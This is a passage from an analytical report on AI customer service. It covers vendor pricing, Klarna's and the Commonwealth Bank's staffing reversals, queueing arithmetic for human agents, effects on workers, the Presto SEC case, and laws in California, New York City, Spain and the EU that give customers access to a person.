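Some vendors charge the client for every conversation, even when the software fails and a human agent finishes it, while others charge only for conversations the software resolves. Zendesk, another large supplier, has counted conversations that AI starts and a person finishes as a separate category since 18 May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*. The article is inconsistent about the price. According to its summary, Zendesk no longer charges for these conversations,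 but according to the main text, it charges "accordingly".

When the vendor doesn't charge for conversations transferred to a person, the client avoids paying for both the software and the human agent. But the vendor then earns money only when customers don't reach a person, which gives it a reason to build software that keeps them talking to the AI. The client can counter this by controlling the escalation settings itself, but this may not help if the client also wants fewer transfers.

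### Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank

Klarna's own figures only partly support the often-repeated story that the Swedish buy-now-pay-later company replaced its human agents with AI and then regretted it.

In February 2024, Klarna announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. According to Fortune (2024), the company expected the assistant to add $40 million to that year's profit. Klarna also claimed that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25 percent and that conversations took an average of two minutes instead of 11. The company froze hiring and cut more than 1,000 roles.

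In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, announced that the company would recruit human agents again. CX Today's *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service* describes his plan for an "Uber-type of setup", in which people work remotely and more flexibly than in a traditional contact centre. According to Fortune (2025), he told the Times that Klarna needed different workers for more complex requests and had realised there would be "a higher value to human connection". Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive (2025) that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna had laid off people with institutional knowledge.

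Klarna did not shrink the assistant, however. A spokesperson called the recruitment "a small test designed to complement our AI setup", as quoted in Briefly's *As lucrative tech jobs vanish, one company is turning to gig work*. In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved 60 million dollars. These figures do not fit the Tuck School of Business account, in which Klarna ended up scaling down its AI system.

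The savings are harder to verify. Customer service and operations cost Klarna 50 million dollars in the third quarter of 2025, up from 42 million a year earlier. That is a 19 percent rise, but active users rose by 32 percent, so the cost per user fell by about a tenth. The assistant was already running in the earlier quarter, so this comparison excludes any initial savings. CX Dive (2025) reports that the cost of customer service per transaction fell from 32 to 19 cents between early 2023 and early 2025. Because a transaction is a payment rather than a customer service contact, this figure would also fall if customers paid more often or had fewer problems, even if each conversation cost the same.

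Klarna (2026) reported in February that it had 49 percent fewer employees than in late 2022, while its revenue had grown by 104 percent. These figures cover the whole company, so they do not show how many people answer customers. Klarna also maintains that customer satisfaction did not drop after the assistant's launch. Leggett wondered whether the approaching stock market listing had influenced how the company presented its savings. Klarna's figures and the complaints could both be accurate. On Taobao, the average rating did not change, even though ratings fell sharply among the few customers whom the AI assistant served.

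In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice assistant, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal and argued that calls were increasing, citing managers' offers of overtime and requests for team leaders to answer phones. In August, the bank apologised, conceded that the jobs were not redundant and let the workers stay. It had misjudged how much human work remained, but the dispute does not show how well the voice assistant answered the calls it took.

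### Why one missing agent can mean a long wait

Slightly underestimating the work left for human agents can make customers wait much longer. Suppose 40 customers an hour ask for a person and each request takes ten minutes on average. That makes 400 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 6.67 agents busy. Seven agents can handle the average load, but they have hardly any spare time to catch up when several customers arrive together or some problems take longer than others.

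The Erlang C formula, which contact centres use to plan staffing, gives the average wait. Let A be the load, here 6.67, and n the number of agents. The chance that a customer has to wait at all is

C = T / (S + T), where T = (Aⁿ/n!) · n/(n − A)

and S is the sum of Aᵏ/k! for k from 0 to n − 1. Each agent finishes six requests an hour, so the average wait in hours is C / (6n − 40). The bottom of this fraction is the spare capacity. With seven agents it is only two requests an hour, and the wait is 0.861/2 = 0.43 hours, or 26 minutes. An eighth agent raises the spare capacity from two to eight requests.

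The last column of the table assumes that an agent costs the company 24 euros an hour, an invented round figure.

| Agents | Average wait | Customers who wait over 15 minutes | Staff cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | The queue keeps growing | – | – |
| 7 | 26 minutes | 52% | €4.20 |
| 8 | 4 minutes | 7% | €4.80 |
| 9 | 1.3 minutes | 1% | €5.40 |

If the company cuts its staff from eight to seven, it saves 24 euros an hour, but its 40 customers together wait almost 15 hours longer, and that waiting does not appear in the company's accounts.

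The formula assumes that nobody hangs up, but some customers do, which shortens the queue for the rest. The average wait for answered calls can therefore look acceptable because many people have given up. A company can promise a human agent by phone or button and still have too few for most customers to reach one during a lunch break.

AI can cause this problem even when it works well. Suppose it cuts requests for a human agent from 40 an hour to 20, and the company also halves its staff, from eight agents to four. Each agent has as much work as before, but the average wait rises from 4 minutes to almost 10, because a small team copes worse with a sudden rush. A fifth agent would bring the wait down to 2 minutes, so the company could cut three of the eight jobs without making customers wait longer, but not four.

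The remaining requests are also likely to take longer, since the assistant handles the easy ones. If eight agents receive 40 requests an hour and the average request takes 11 minutes instead of 10, the wait triples to about 12 minutes. With seven agents, an average of 10.5 minutes takes up all their time, and the queue never clears.

The same arithmetic gives managers a reason to hurry their staff. If seven agents each spend 9 minutes on a request instead of 10, the wait falls from 26 minutes to 5.5, nearly as much as if the company had hired an eighth. But agents might save that minute by not checking a delivery date. PYMNTS reports that the California Chamber of Commerce similarly objected that the state's new 15-minute limit for reaching a person would push agents to end calls faster. A company can keep waits short without rushing agents if it hires enough people, but it may be trying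 to avoid that cost.

Some companies may ration human service by how much a customer spends. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, has promised that customers can always reach a person, but he also said in June 2025 that human customer service would always be "a VIP thing", according to ITPro. Charging for faster service does not wrong a customer with a simple question, but it does wrong one who cannot contest a refusal in time because the cheaper queue is too slow. Her chance of a hearing then depends on what she can pay.

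### What remains for the workers

Suppose an agent handles 60 contacts a day, six of them from angry customers. If an AI assistant handles half of all contacts, all of them calm, and she still handles 60, she deals with twelve angry customers a day. She also loses the short, friendly exchanges in which she could recover. If her pay depends on the number of chats, as on Taobao, longer cases also lower her income. CX Today raises doubts about hiring gig workers for this work because the tasks left for people are more complex.

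Taobao's supervision trial was too short to measure lasting strain on workers, but they put in less effort after emotional escalations, which may be an early sign of it.

A tool that drafts replies can make the work easier. In Zhang and Narayandas's *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, human agents at an American meal delivery company reported their mood at the end of each working day in 2021, on a seven-point scale from "very unhappy" to "very happy". This appears to be the same trial as the one at the subscription company, because the first agents in both received the tool on the same day. The company offered AI suggestions only in chat, so agents who answered only emails or telephone calls served as a comparison.

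Agents who worked only in chat reported a better mood once they had the tool, but the mood of those who also answered emails or calls got worse, enough to lower the average across all agents. On the days when this second group worked in chat, their mood improved about as much as that of their chat-only colleagues. It dropped on the days when they had to work without the tool's suggestions. Zhang and Narayandas attribute the drop to agents finding ordinary calls and emails more tedious by comparison after using the tool.

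The tool also made agents less likely to be either unhappy or very happy. The odds that an agent felt at least neutral rather than unhappy roughly doubled, while the odds that a happy agent was "very happy" rather than moderately happy fell by about 60 percent. In interviews, agents described solving a customer's problem as rewarding. The researchers suggest that an agent who mostly clicks on suggestions may wonder whether she or the software helped the customer.

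New agents benefited most. Without the tool, an average agent needed more than a year's experience to be as happy as a beginner who had it. That could help a company keep new staff, but the study did not measure resignations. It also does not include the number of agents who took part. The company did not randomise who worked in several channels, so agents who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. The most important limit is that people using the tool still handled the easy conversations, so the results are no reason to expect the same benefit at a company whose AI assistant takes those conversations away.

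Agents who rely on the assistant can also lose skill, and a company may notice only when it needs people again. Klarna could hire new agents in 2025, but it could not quickly replace what the old ones had known about its customers and systems. An agent who spends years approving drafts may also find it harder to get a job that requires solving problems alone. Mitchell and colleagues suggest regular work without the assistant as a remedy, but this would use up part of the time the company saves.

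### Watching the watchers

Human agents now also work under closer observation. Anshuman Singh, who runs the British arm of the outsourcing company HGS, told ITPro that traditional contact centres audit 1 to 3 percent of interactions, while AI can score every call and chat and analyse its tone. Singh has an interest in promoting the technology because his company runs customer service for others, but complete coverage could also help customers. Software could compare every refusal with the customer's records and find wronged customers who never complained.

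A company can just as easily use tone scores to rank its workers. An agent who correctly refuses an invalid claim may end the chat with an angry customer and a low score, while a colleague who cheerfully gives a false deadline scores well. Once AI handles the calm customers, scores will probably fall for the agents who handle the rest, even if they work as well as before. To rank agents fairly, managers would have to compare them only on similar cases and let them contest a score, as a customer should be able to contest a refusal.

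Fear of a low score can also weaken the agent's check on the AI. She has less reason to look up the delivery date if she loses points for slow replies, and less reason to change the suggested text if she loses points for departing from it. Rewarding her for catching errors would encourage her to do both, but the company would then have to establish which replies were wrong instead of scoring their tone.

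Accent masking software alters a worker's speech in real time to make it sound more familiar to the customer. It could spare workers from abuse and make calls easier to understand. Singh objects that requiring it, especially without genuine consent, implies that employees' natural speech is inadequate. A worker who can choose whether to use the tool, without losing pay if she declines, is in a very different position from one whose employer imposes it.

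### People hidden behind automation

In these cases, the employer at least acknowledges that people do the work. Presto Automation, an American technology company, sold restaurants a voice system that took drive-through orders. In December 2023, Bloomberg reported that off-site workers in countries such as the Philippines helped with more than 70 percent of the orders.

In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Presto had misled investors by claiming that its system eliminated the need for people to take orders, when the vast majority of orders required human intervention. Presto had also failed to disclose that the first version it sold relied on another company's speech recognition. It settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine, partly because of the company's poor finances.

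The workers' help was probably good for customers, since correcting a misheard order prevents a wrong meal. Presto did harm by concealing that help, because investors and restaurants could not judge how much labour the system needed, and customers did not know that a distant worker might be listening. Hiding the workers also makes it easier to pay them badly or blame the software for their mistakes. The SEC's case protected investors, but a company that told its investors the truth could still hide these workers from drive-through customers.

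Concealing from customers that staff are involved can also save staff time, as it did in the experiment by Gnewuch and colleagues, so a company that discloses their involvement may spend more on staff than a competitor that conceals it.

Every form of human review also reduces customers' privacy. If a company samples 2 percent of 100,000 chats, its reviewers read 2,000 conversations, including those of customers who expected only software to see what they wrote. A person who watches chats live sees even more. Privacy risks would remain without human reviewers, because AI systems store recordings and personal details that criminals can steal.

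### Whether uncaught failures cost more

Supporters of human review can reply that these costs are small compared with the harm it prevents. In the worked example with 100,000 chats, reviewers read 6,100 flagged chats and corrected 672 harmful replies. At three minutes per chat and 24 euros an hour, the reviews cost 7,320 euros, or about 11 euros per corrected reply. Reviewers also made 245 new mistakes, which raises the cost to about 17 euros per net failure prevented. If every failure costs a customer 140 euros, as in the coat case, review saves customers far more than it costs.

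The result depends on how often the AI assistant is wrong. If the rate of harmful replies falls from 2 to 0.2 percent and nothing else changes, the reviewers correct only 67 replies but still wrongly change about 250 good ones. The company then pays for a review that wrongs more customers than it helps. With these numbers, the review helps customers overall only when more than about 0.74 percent of the assistant's replies are harmful. Reviewers who make fewer mistakes would lower that threshold, so a company has to measure the errors they add as well as those they catch.

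The comparison also combines costs that fall on different people. A customer wrongly denied a refund loses 140 euros, but the company keeps that money, so a reviewer who corrects the mistake costs the company both the refund and the reviewer's wages. The company gains only if the customer would otherwise have left, complained or sued. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, which would not cover one agent's wages for long. Human review can therefore be worth its cost overall but still be a poor investment for the company that pays for it.

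Software that calculates return deadlines is an alternative to human review. It could prevent the coat error in every chat without making customers wait for a reviewer or having one read their private conversations. The case for paying people is strongest when a deadline rule can't settle the matter, for example when a customer gives a reason for an exception or the records are wrong.

A company could measure the benefits and burdens of human review in its own service by randomly assigning chats to different levels of review, including automatic checks alone, while keeping a person easy to reach in every group. It would then check a random sample of chats from each group against customers' records, whether or not anyone had complained, and add up the money customers wrongly lost. It would also count paid staff hours, the number of conversations staff read, and customers' waiting time, including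 that of people who gave up. Strain on workers builds up over months, so the company would need to study it separately. It could randomly assign teams to different mixes of easy and difficult cases and track their sick leave and resignations for a year.

The audit is the laborious part. The sample size suggested for the drafting trials is about 11,000 chats in each of two groups. Reading them all at three minutes each would take 1,100 hours and cost 26,400 euros at the wage assumed here.

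## Laws that give customers a way to reach a person

A company that wrongly keeps a customer's money has little to gain from employing staff who would return it, so legislators have begun to require companies to make human agents available. California has passed a law, New York City has proposed a rule, and Spain and the European Union also have rules. Most of these measures would do little for a customer who reaches an agent without the power to help.

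### Three different rights

A law can give customers the right to know they are dealing with a machine, the right to reach a person, or the right to have a person with authority review a decision. A customer can have any of these rights without the others, though politicians and companies often treat them as one.

Suppose the AI assistant tells the coat customer that it is software, then refuses her refund because it counts the refund period from the order date. She presses a button and reaches a friendly human agent four minutes later. He must follow a script that uses the same date, and he can't approve a refund that the system has rejected. The company has disclosed its use of AI and connected her to a person quickly, but it still hasn't refunded her 140 euros.

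### California's 15-minute rule

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the legal text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), it applies to businesses with more than $500 million in yearly revenue across the United States and covers customers with a California account address. During business hours, these companies must offer a simple way to ask for a human agent on every platform where they provide customer service. They must then try in good faith to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give her an appointment within one business day.

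The law also requires the company to try to keep each wait after the first connection to 15 minutes and their total to an hour, including time in escalation queues. A business that passed customers from one queue to another, as Vonage allegedly did with people who wanted to cancel, would find this requirement harder to meet than the first.

A company that exceeds a time limit does not necessarily break the law. It has made a good-faith effort if it follows commercially reasonable standards designed to meet the limits, so one customer's 40-minute wait on a busy afternoon is weak evidence of a violation. The law also excuses delays caused by emergencies, outages and other events beyond the company's control. The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. A company without a telephone line on 1 January 2027 does not have to open one if customers can promptly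 reach a person in another way.

Hospitals and credit bureaus are exempt, as are telephone and water services that comply with certain state rules. Hospitals are exempt even though the office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), who wrote the bill, argued that delays in reaching a person can affect access to medicines and health care. A large pharmacy chain would still be covered. Zbur's own example concerns a pharmacy that kept him on hold for more than four hours when he was trying to get medicines for his mother, according to TecnoAndroid's *California, legge anti chatbot*. He drove there and found that nobody was trying to answer the telephone. A chatbot did not cause this delay, which may be why the law limits waits for human agents as well as regulating software.

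Only public prosecutors can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to 5,000 dollars for a first violation and 10,000 dollars for each later one. The Act does not define what counts as a single violation. Failing 1,000 customers could cost a company almost 10 million dollars if each customer counts separately, but at most 5,000 dollars if a badly staffed month counts as one violation. A company with 500 million dollars in annual revenue takes in 5,000 dollars about every five minutes. Customers can't sue under the Act, but National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access* notes that they may be able to cite a violation in a claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law.

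Legislators weakened the bill's protections for customers who don't know their options. The June 2026 version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), required a "simple, clear, and conspicuous" way to ask for a person. The final law requires only a simple one, and a company complies if its system responds to commonly understood commands or spoken requests. Customers may therefore have to think of asking, which one person interviewed in Malta never did. An earlier draft also required companies to run a complaints process for customers who could not get help from a human agent, but the final law does not.

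### New York City's proposal

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed its own rule on 20 October 2026. It would cover telephone menus and older chatbots as well as AI assistants, and it may apply to businesses outside the city that serve its residents. Commissioner Samuel Levine accused companies of using technology to ignore complaints and block refunds, and said he feared that AI would make this worse (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*).

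A New York proposal would require companies to tell customers at the start that they are dealing with an automated system, according to Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026). Companies would also have to let customers transfer to a person in a single step, such as a button or a voice command, without going through more automated stages or explaining why. If no one was available or the queue was unreasonably long, the company could instead offer another way to reach a person, such as a telephone number with opening hours or a form for leaving a message.

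New York City's proposed rules would presume that a company is deceiving its customers if it gives them no way to reach a person, and the company would have to prove otherwise. Unlike California, the city sets no time limit. National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems* adds that companies could not escape responsibility for unlawful conduct by blaming their technology. Air Canada made a similar argument and lost.

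The proposal also covers wrong answers. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) quotes a ban on advertising customer service while answering inquiries with "unresponsive, irrelevant, or erroneous information". The false deadline for the coat is erroneous information, but the wording leaves open whether one such answer violates the ban or the company has to give them repeatedly. Steven Fulop, who heads the business group Partnership for New York City, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had solved a problem. That is hard to judge from a company's own figures, because the company may count a customer's silence as success. An inspector can more easily establish whether the chatbot gave false information about the coat, by comparing its answer with the company's rules and the customer's order.

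Companies would have to keep records for three years showing whether the system offered a transfer in each automated conversation, whether the customer used it and what happened next, PYMNTS reports. Fines would start at 525 dollars and rise to 3,500 dollars for a third violation within two years, and companies might also have to compensate customers. The rule would not cover businesses under exclusive federal jurisdiction, such as airlines and national banks, so it would not apply to a dispute like Moffatt's even if it arose in New York.

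The rule was still a proposal on 26 November 2026, when WilmerHale published *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). National Law Review gives 19 November as the date of both the public hearing and the comment deadline, while Legal 500 gives 18 December. The proposal has no effective date. A separate bill, the POWER Act, would let customers and nonprofit organisations sue under the city's consumer protection laws, which might allow them to enforce this rule themselves.

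### Spain and the European Union

Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service covers large companies and suppliers of basic services such as water, energy and telecommunications. It came into force on 28 December 2025 and gave them a year to adapt. Companies cannot make an automated system the only way to get help. They must answer 95 percent of calls within three minutes on average and complaints within 15 working days. Consumer authorities can fine companies that break these rules.

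The European Union's Directive 2023/2673 gives a more limited right to customers who buy financial services at a distance, such as a loan through a website. Member states have had to apply it since 19 June 2026. When a seller uses online tools such as chatbots, the customer can ask for human intervention before she signs and, in justified cases, afterwards. The right is part of the seller's duty to explain the product properly. She can have a person explain what happens if she misses a payment, but the right doesn't require that person to reconsider a decision.

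EU law on ordinary online shopping has focused on the means of contact. In July 2019, in a German consumer federation's case against Amazon, the Court of Justice held that a seller did not always have to provide a telephone number. It could offer another channel, such as chat or a call-back service, if customers could contact it quickly and communicate with it efficiently. Legislators had already decided to change the rule, and since May 2022 online sellers have had to give customers a telephone number and an email address before the sale. Neither the judgment nor the new rule expressly requires a person to answer. Whether a customer can communicate efficiently with a seller that answers only through an AI assistant may well depend on how good the assistant is.

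### When EU law requires a person who can decide

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closest to a right of review. Since May 2018, it has restricted decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it or the person explicitly consents, but it must then let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Data protection authorities can impose fines of up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and people can also go to court.

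The coat customer would first have to show that Article 22 applies. Losing 140 euros may not be significant enough, although she could argue that refusing her money the company owes her has a legal effect, whatever the amount. A customer has a stronger case if the software closes their account or refuses them credit.

She would also have to show that software made the decision alone. If the scripted human agent formally confirms the refusal, the company can claim that a person decided. However, the European data protection authorities' guidelines on Article 22 call for someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, and do not accept a token gesture. In 2023, a court in Amsterdam similarly found that people's involvement in Uber's decisions to remove certain drivers was little more than symbolic. The same year, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be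 an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. An agent who can only repeat the AI assistant's refusal should therefore not be enough to take the case outside Article 22.

The EU's AI Act also requires companies that use a high-risk AI system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but this rarely applies to customer service. The high-risk category is limited to uses that could seriously affect people's safety or fundamental rights, such as hiring, exam grading, judging whether someone can repay a loan, and setting prices for life and health insurance. An assistant that answers questions about parcels and returns does not qualify, even if it makes the same small mistake with thousands of customers. For ordinary service chatbots, the Act only requires that customers be told they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

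Classifying them as high-risk would not by itself solve the coat customer's problem either, because the oversight duty requires the company to have someone watch the system but does not give her a way to reach that person.

### The customer who reaches a scripted agent

| Rule | Know that it is a machine | Reach a person | Get a review by someone who can change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1609 | If customers would probably be misled | Yes, in 15 minutes or by appointment | No |
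| New York City's proposal | Yes, at the start | Yes, in one step or by another route | No |
| Spain's Law 10/2025 | Covered by the AI Act | Yes | Only a deadline for answering complaints |
| Directive 2023/2673 | Covered by the AI Act | Yes, for financial services | No |
| EU rules on contacting online sellers | Covered by the AI Act | Quick contact, but not expressly with a person | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No, though companies must disclose automated decisions | Only as part of a review | Yes, for significant decisions that software makes alone |
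| AI Act, ordinary service chatbots | Yes, unless obvious | No | No |

In California, the company in the example would have complied fully with AB 1609. The law defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides service or support for the business, regardless of what that person has the authority to decide, so one of Vonage's retention agents would qualify. The limit on escalation queues helps a customer who is waiting for a supervisor, but the law does not require the company to have a supervisor who can approve her refund.

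New York's rule would help the coat customer a little more, because she could report the false deadline to the city as erroneous information, and the city could try to get her money back if it took up the case. The rule would not make the company hear her complaint. Law professor Adam Levitin, whose criticism National Law Review summarises, doubts that human representatives will solve customers' problems if they have to follow scripts or lack authority.

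A right to reach a person still has value. Many human agents can correct a wrong date themselves, and in the survey by Kagan and colleagues, customers recalled human agents resolving about four in five of their requests. But a company that wants to comply cheaply can hire people who answer quickly and have no authority to make decisions, because a prosecutor can check speed more easily than authority.

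A law that requires a real review has to define one, and Colorado is now trying to do so. Its Automated Decision-Making Technology Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers consequential decisions, which probably don't include most refunds. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that speakers at an October hearing asked whether regulators should judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether it changes the outcome. Outcomes alone are a poor test, because reviewers who uphold 95 percent of refusals may be right or may be approving whatever the software decided. A regulator could tell the difference by checking a random sample of the upheld refusals against customers' records. It could also ask what the reviewers saw and whether they had the authority to decide differently.

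### Should customers have to pay for a person?

Supporters of these laws fear that contact with a person will become a paid extra. Klarna's chief executive has compared such contact to VIP treatment. Older and disabled customers may find automated systems hardest to use, and poorer customers are the least able to pay to reach a person instead. Someone who has to pay 10 euros to contest a 12-euro charge that the company made by mistake will probably let the company keep the money.

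Levitin warns that companies may pass on the cost of free human contact through higher prices, so that customers who never need help would pay for those who do. But the amount per customer can be small. If 5 percent of a million customers each have one more conversation with a human agent in a year, and each conversation costs 8 dollars, the company spends an extra 400,000 dollars, or 40 cents per customer. A low-priced service whose customers often need help would have to raise its prices by much more.

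A personal adviser who plans a traveller's holiday is an additional service, whereas a company already owes its customers a review of a wrong bill. It could charge for the adviser and still have someone look at the bill for free.

The laws only partly limit charging customers for access to a person. AB 1609 does not mention fees for speaking to a person. It also excludes at least the free version of services that customers can pay to upgrade, so someone locked out of a free account may have no right to a person while a subscriber does. An American credit rule, which National Law Review cites as the nearest precedent for New York's proposal, generally bars lenders from charging for a payment method but allows a fee when a live representative speeds up the payment. In the EU, by contrast, a seller with a telephone line for questions about existing contracts cannot charge more than the basic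 rate for those calls.

### Hurried calls and security risks

The California Chamber of Commerce and ten other business groups opposed AB 1609 in an April letter (CalChamber, 2026). They argued that fixed time limits would push agents to rush one customer to reach the next, causing mistakes and stressing workers. For example, when a caller claims to be settling a dead relative's pension, the company has to confirm the death and the caller's identity and legal authority. Skipping any of these checks could let a fraudster take the money.

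At that point, the bill allowed five minutes for a single hold and ten minutes in total. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) also called these limits too rigid. Legislators then extended them to 15 minutes for a single hold and an hour in total, and added the appointment and the good-faith defence. The final law limits waits but not the length of a conversation or the time a company takes to decide, so a company can still spend days checking a death certificate.

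The objection is still partly right, because hurrying agents may be the cheapest way to meet the limits. The limit on holds could also discourage agents from consulting supervisors. The Chamber pointed out that new agents often keep callers waiting while they do this. In the coat case, a five-minute hold to ask someone with authority could be the most useful part of the call. Counting consultation time separately from other waiting time would reduce this problem, though a company might then label ordinary queues as consultation.

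The Chamber's other main warning was that telephone service creates security risks, because agents find it hard to verify a caller's identity and recorded calls contain sensitive personal details. The first risk is real, as the Clorox case shows, where help desk workers allegedly reset passwords for an impostor. But that is more a reason to stop agents from skipping identity checks than to stop customers from speaking to them. The final law also lets companies without telephone service use other channels.

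Despite the changes, the Chamber asked the governor to veto the bill. In a letter of 4 September, it argued that companies should have to provide a person only when necessary, TecnoAndroid reports. That rule would save money on simple questions, but it leaves open who decides when a person is necessary. If the company's software decides, the coat customer may never reach anyone, because the assistant treats her case as correctly settled.

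Both sides also have an interest in the outcome. The bill's sponsor, the Communications Workers of America, is a union whose members could gain jobs, and the companies opposing the bill would have to pay for those jobs.

### No measured effects yet

No published measurements show whether any of these rules has reduced wrongful refusals or other harm to customers. California's law is not yet in force, New York's is only a proposal, and Spanish companies are at the end of the year they were given to adapt. California's legislators mostly had evidence about what people want. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites a company's survey of 594 consumers in which 81 percent said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. This preference explains why the law is popular, but the survey does not show that customers get better answers from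 a person.

Researchers could use AB 1609 to test whether access to a person changes how companies treat customers, because the law protects customers based on their account address. If a company offers the new route to a person only to Californians, researchers could compare how its treatment of Californians and of customers in other states changes after January 2027. They would need to audit refusals in both groups. If the company offers everyone the same route, researchers would have to compare it with businesses below the law's revenue threshold, which may differ in other ways.

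New York's logs would cover far more conversations. For the coat customer, the log would record that the assistant offered a transfer, that she accepted and that a person answered. The most important information is whether the refusal was correct and whether that person could have changed it, but the log would not have to include either.
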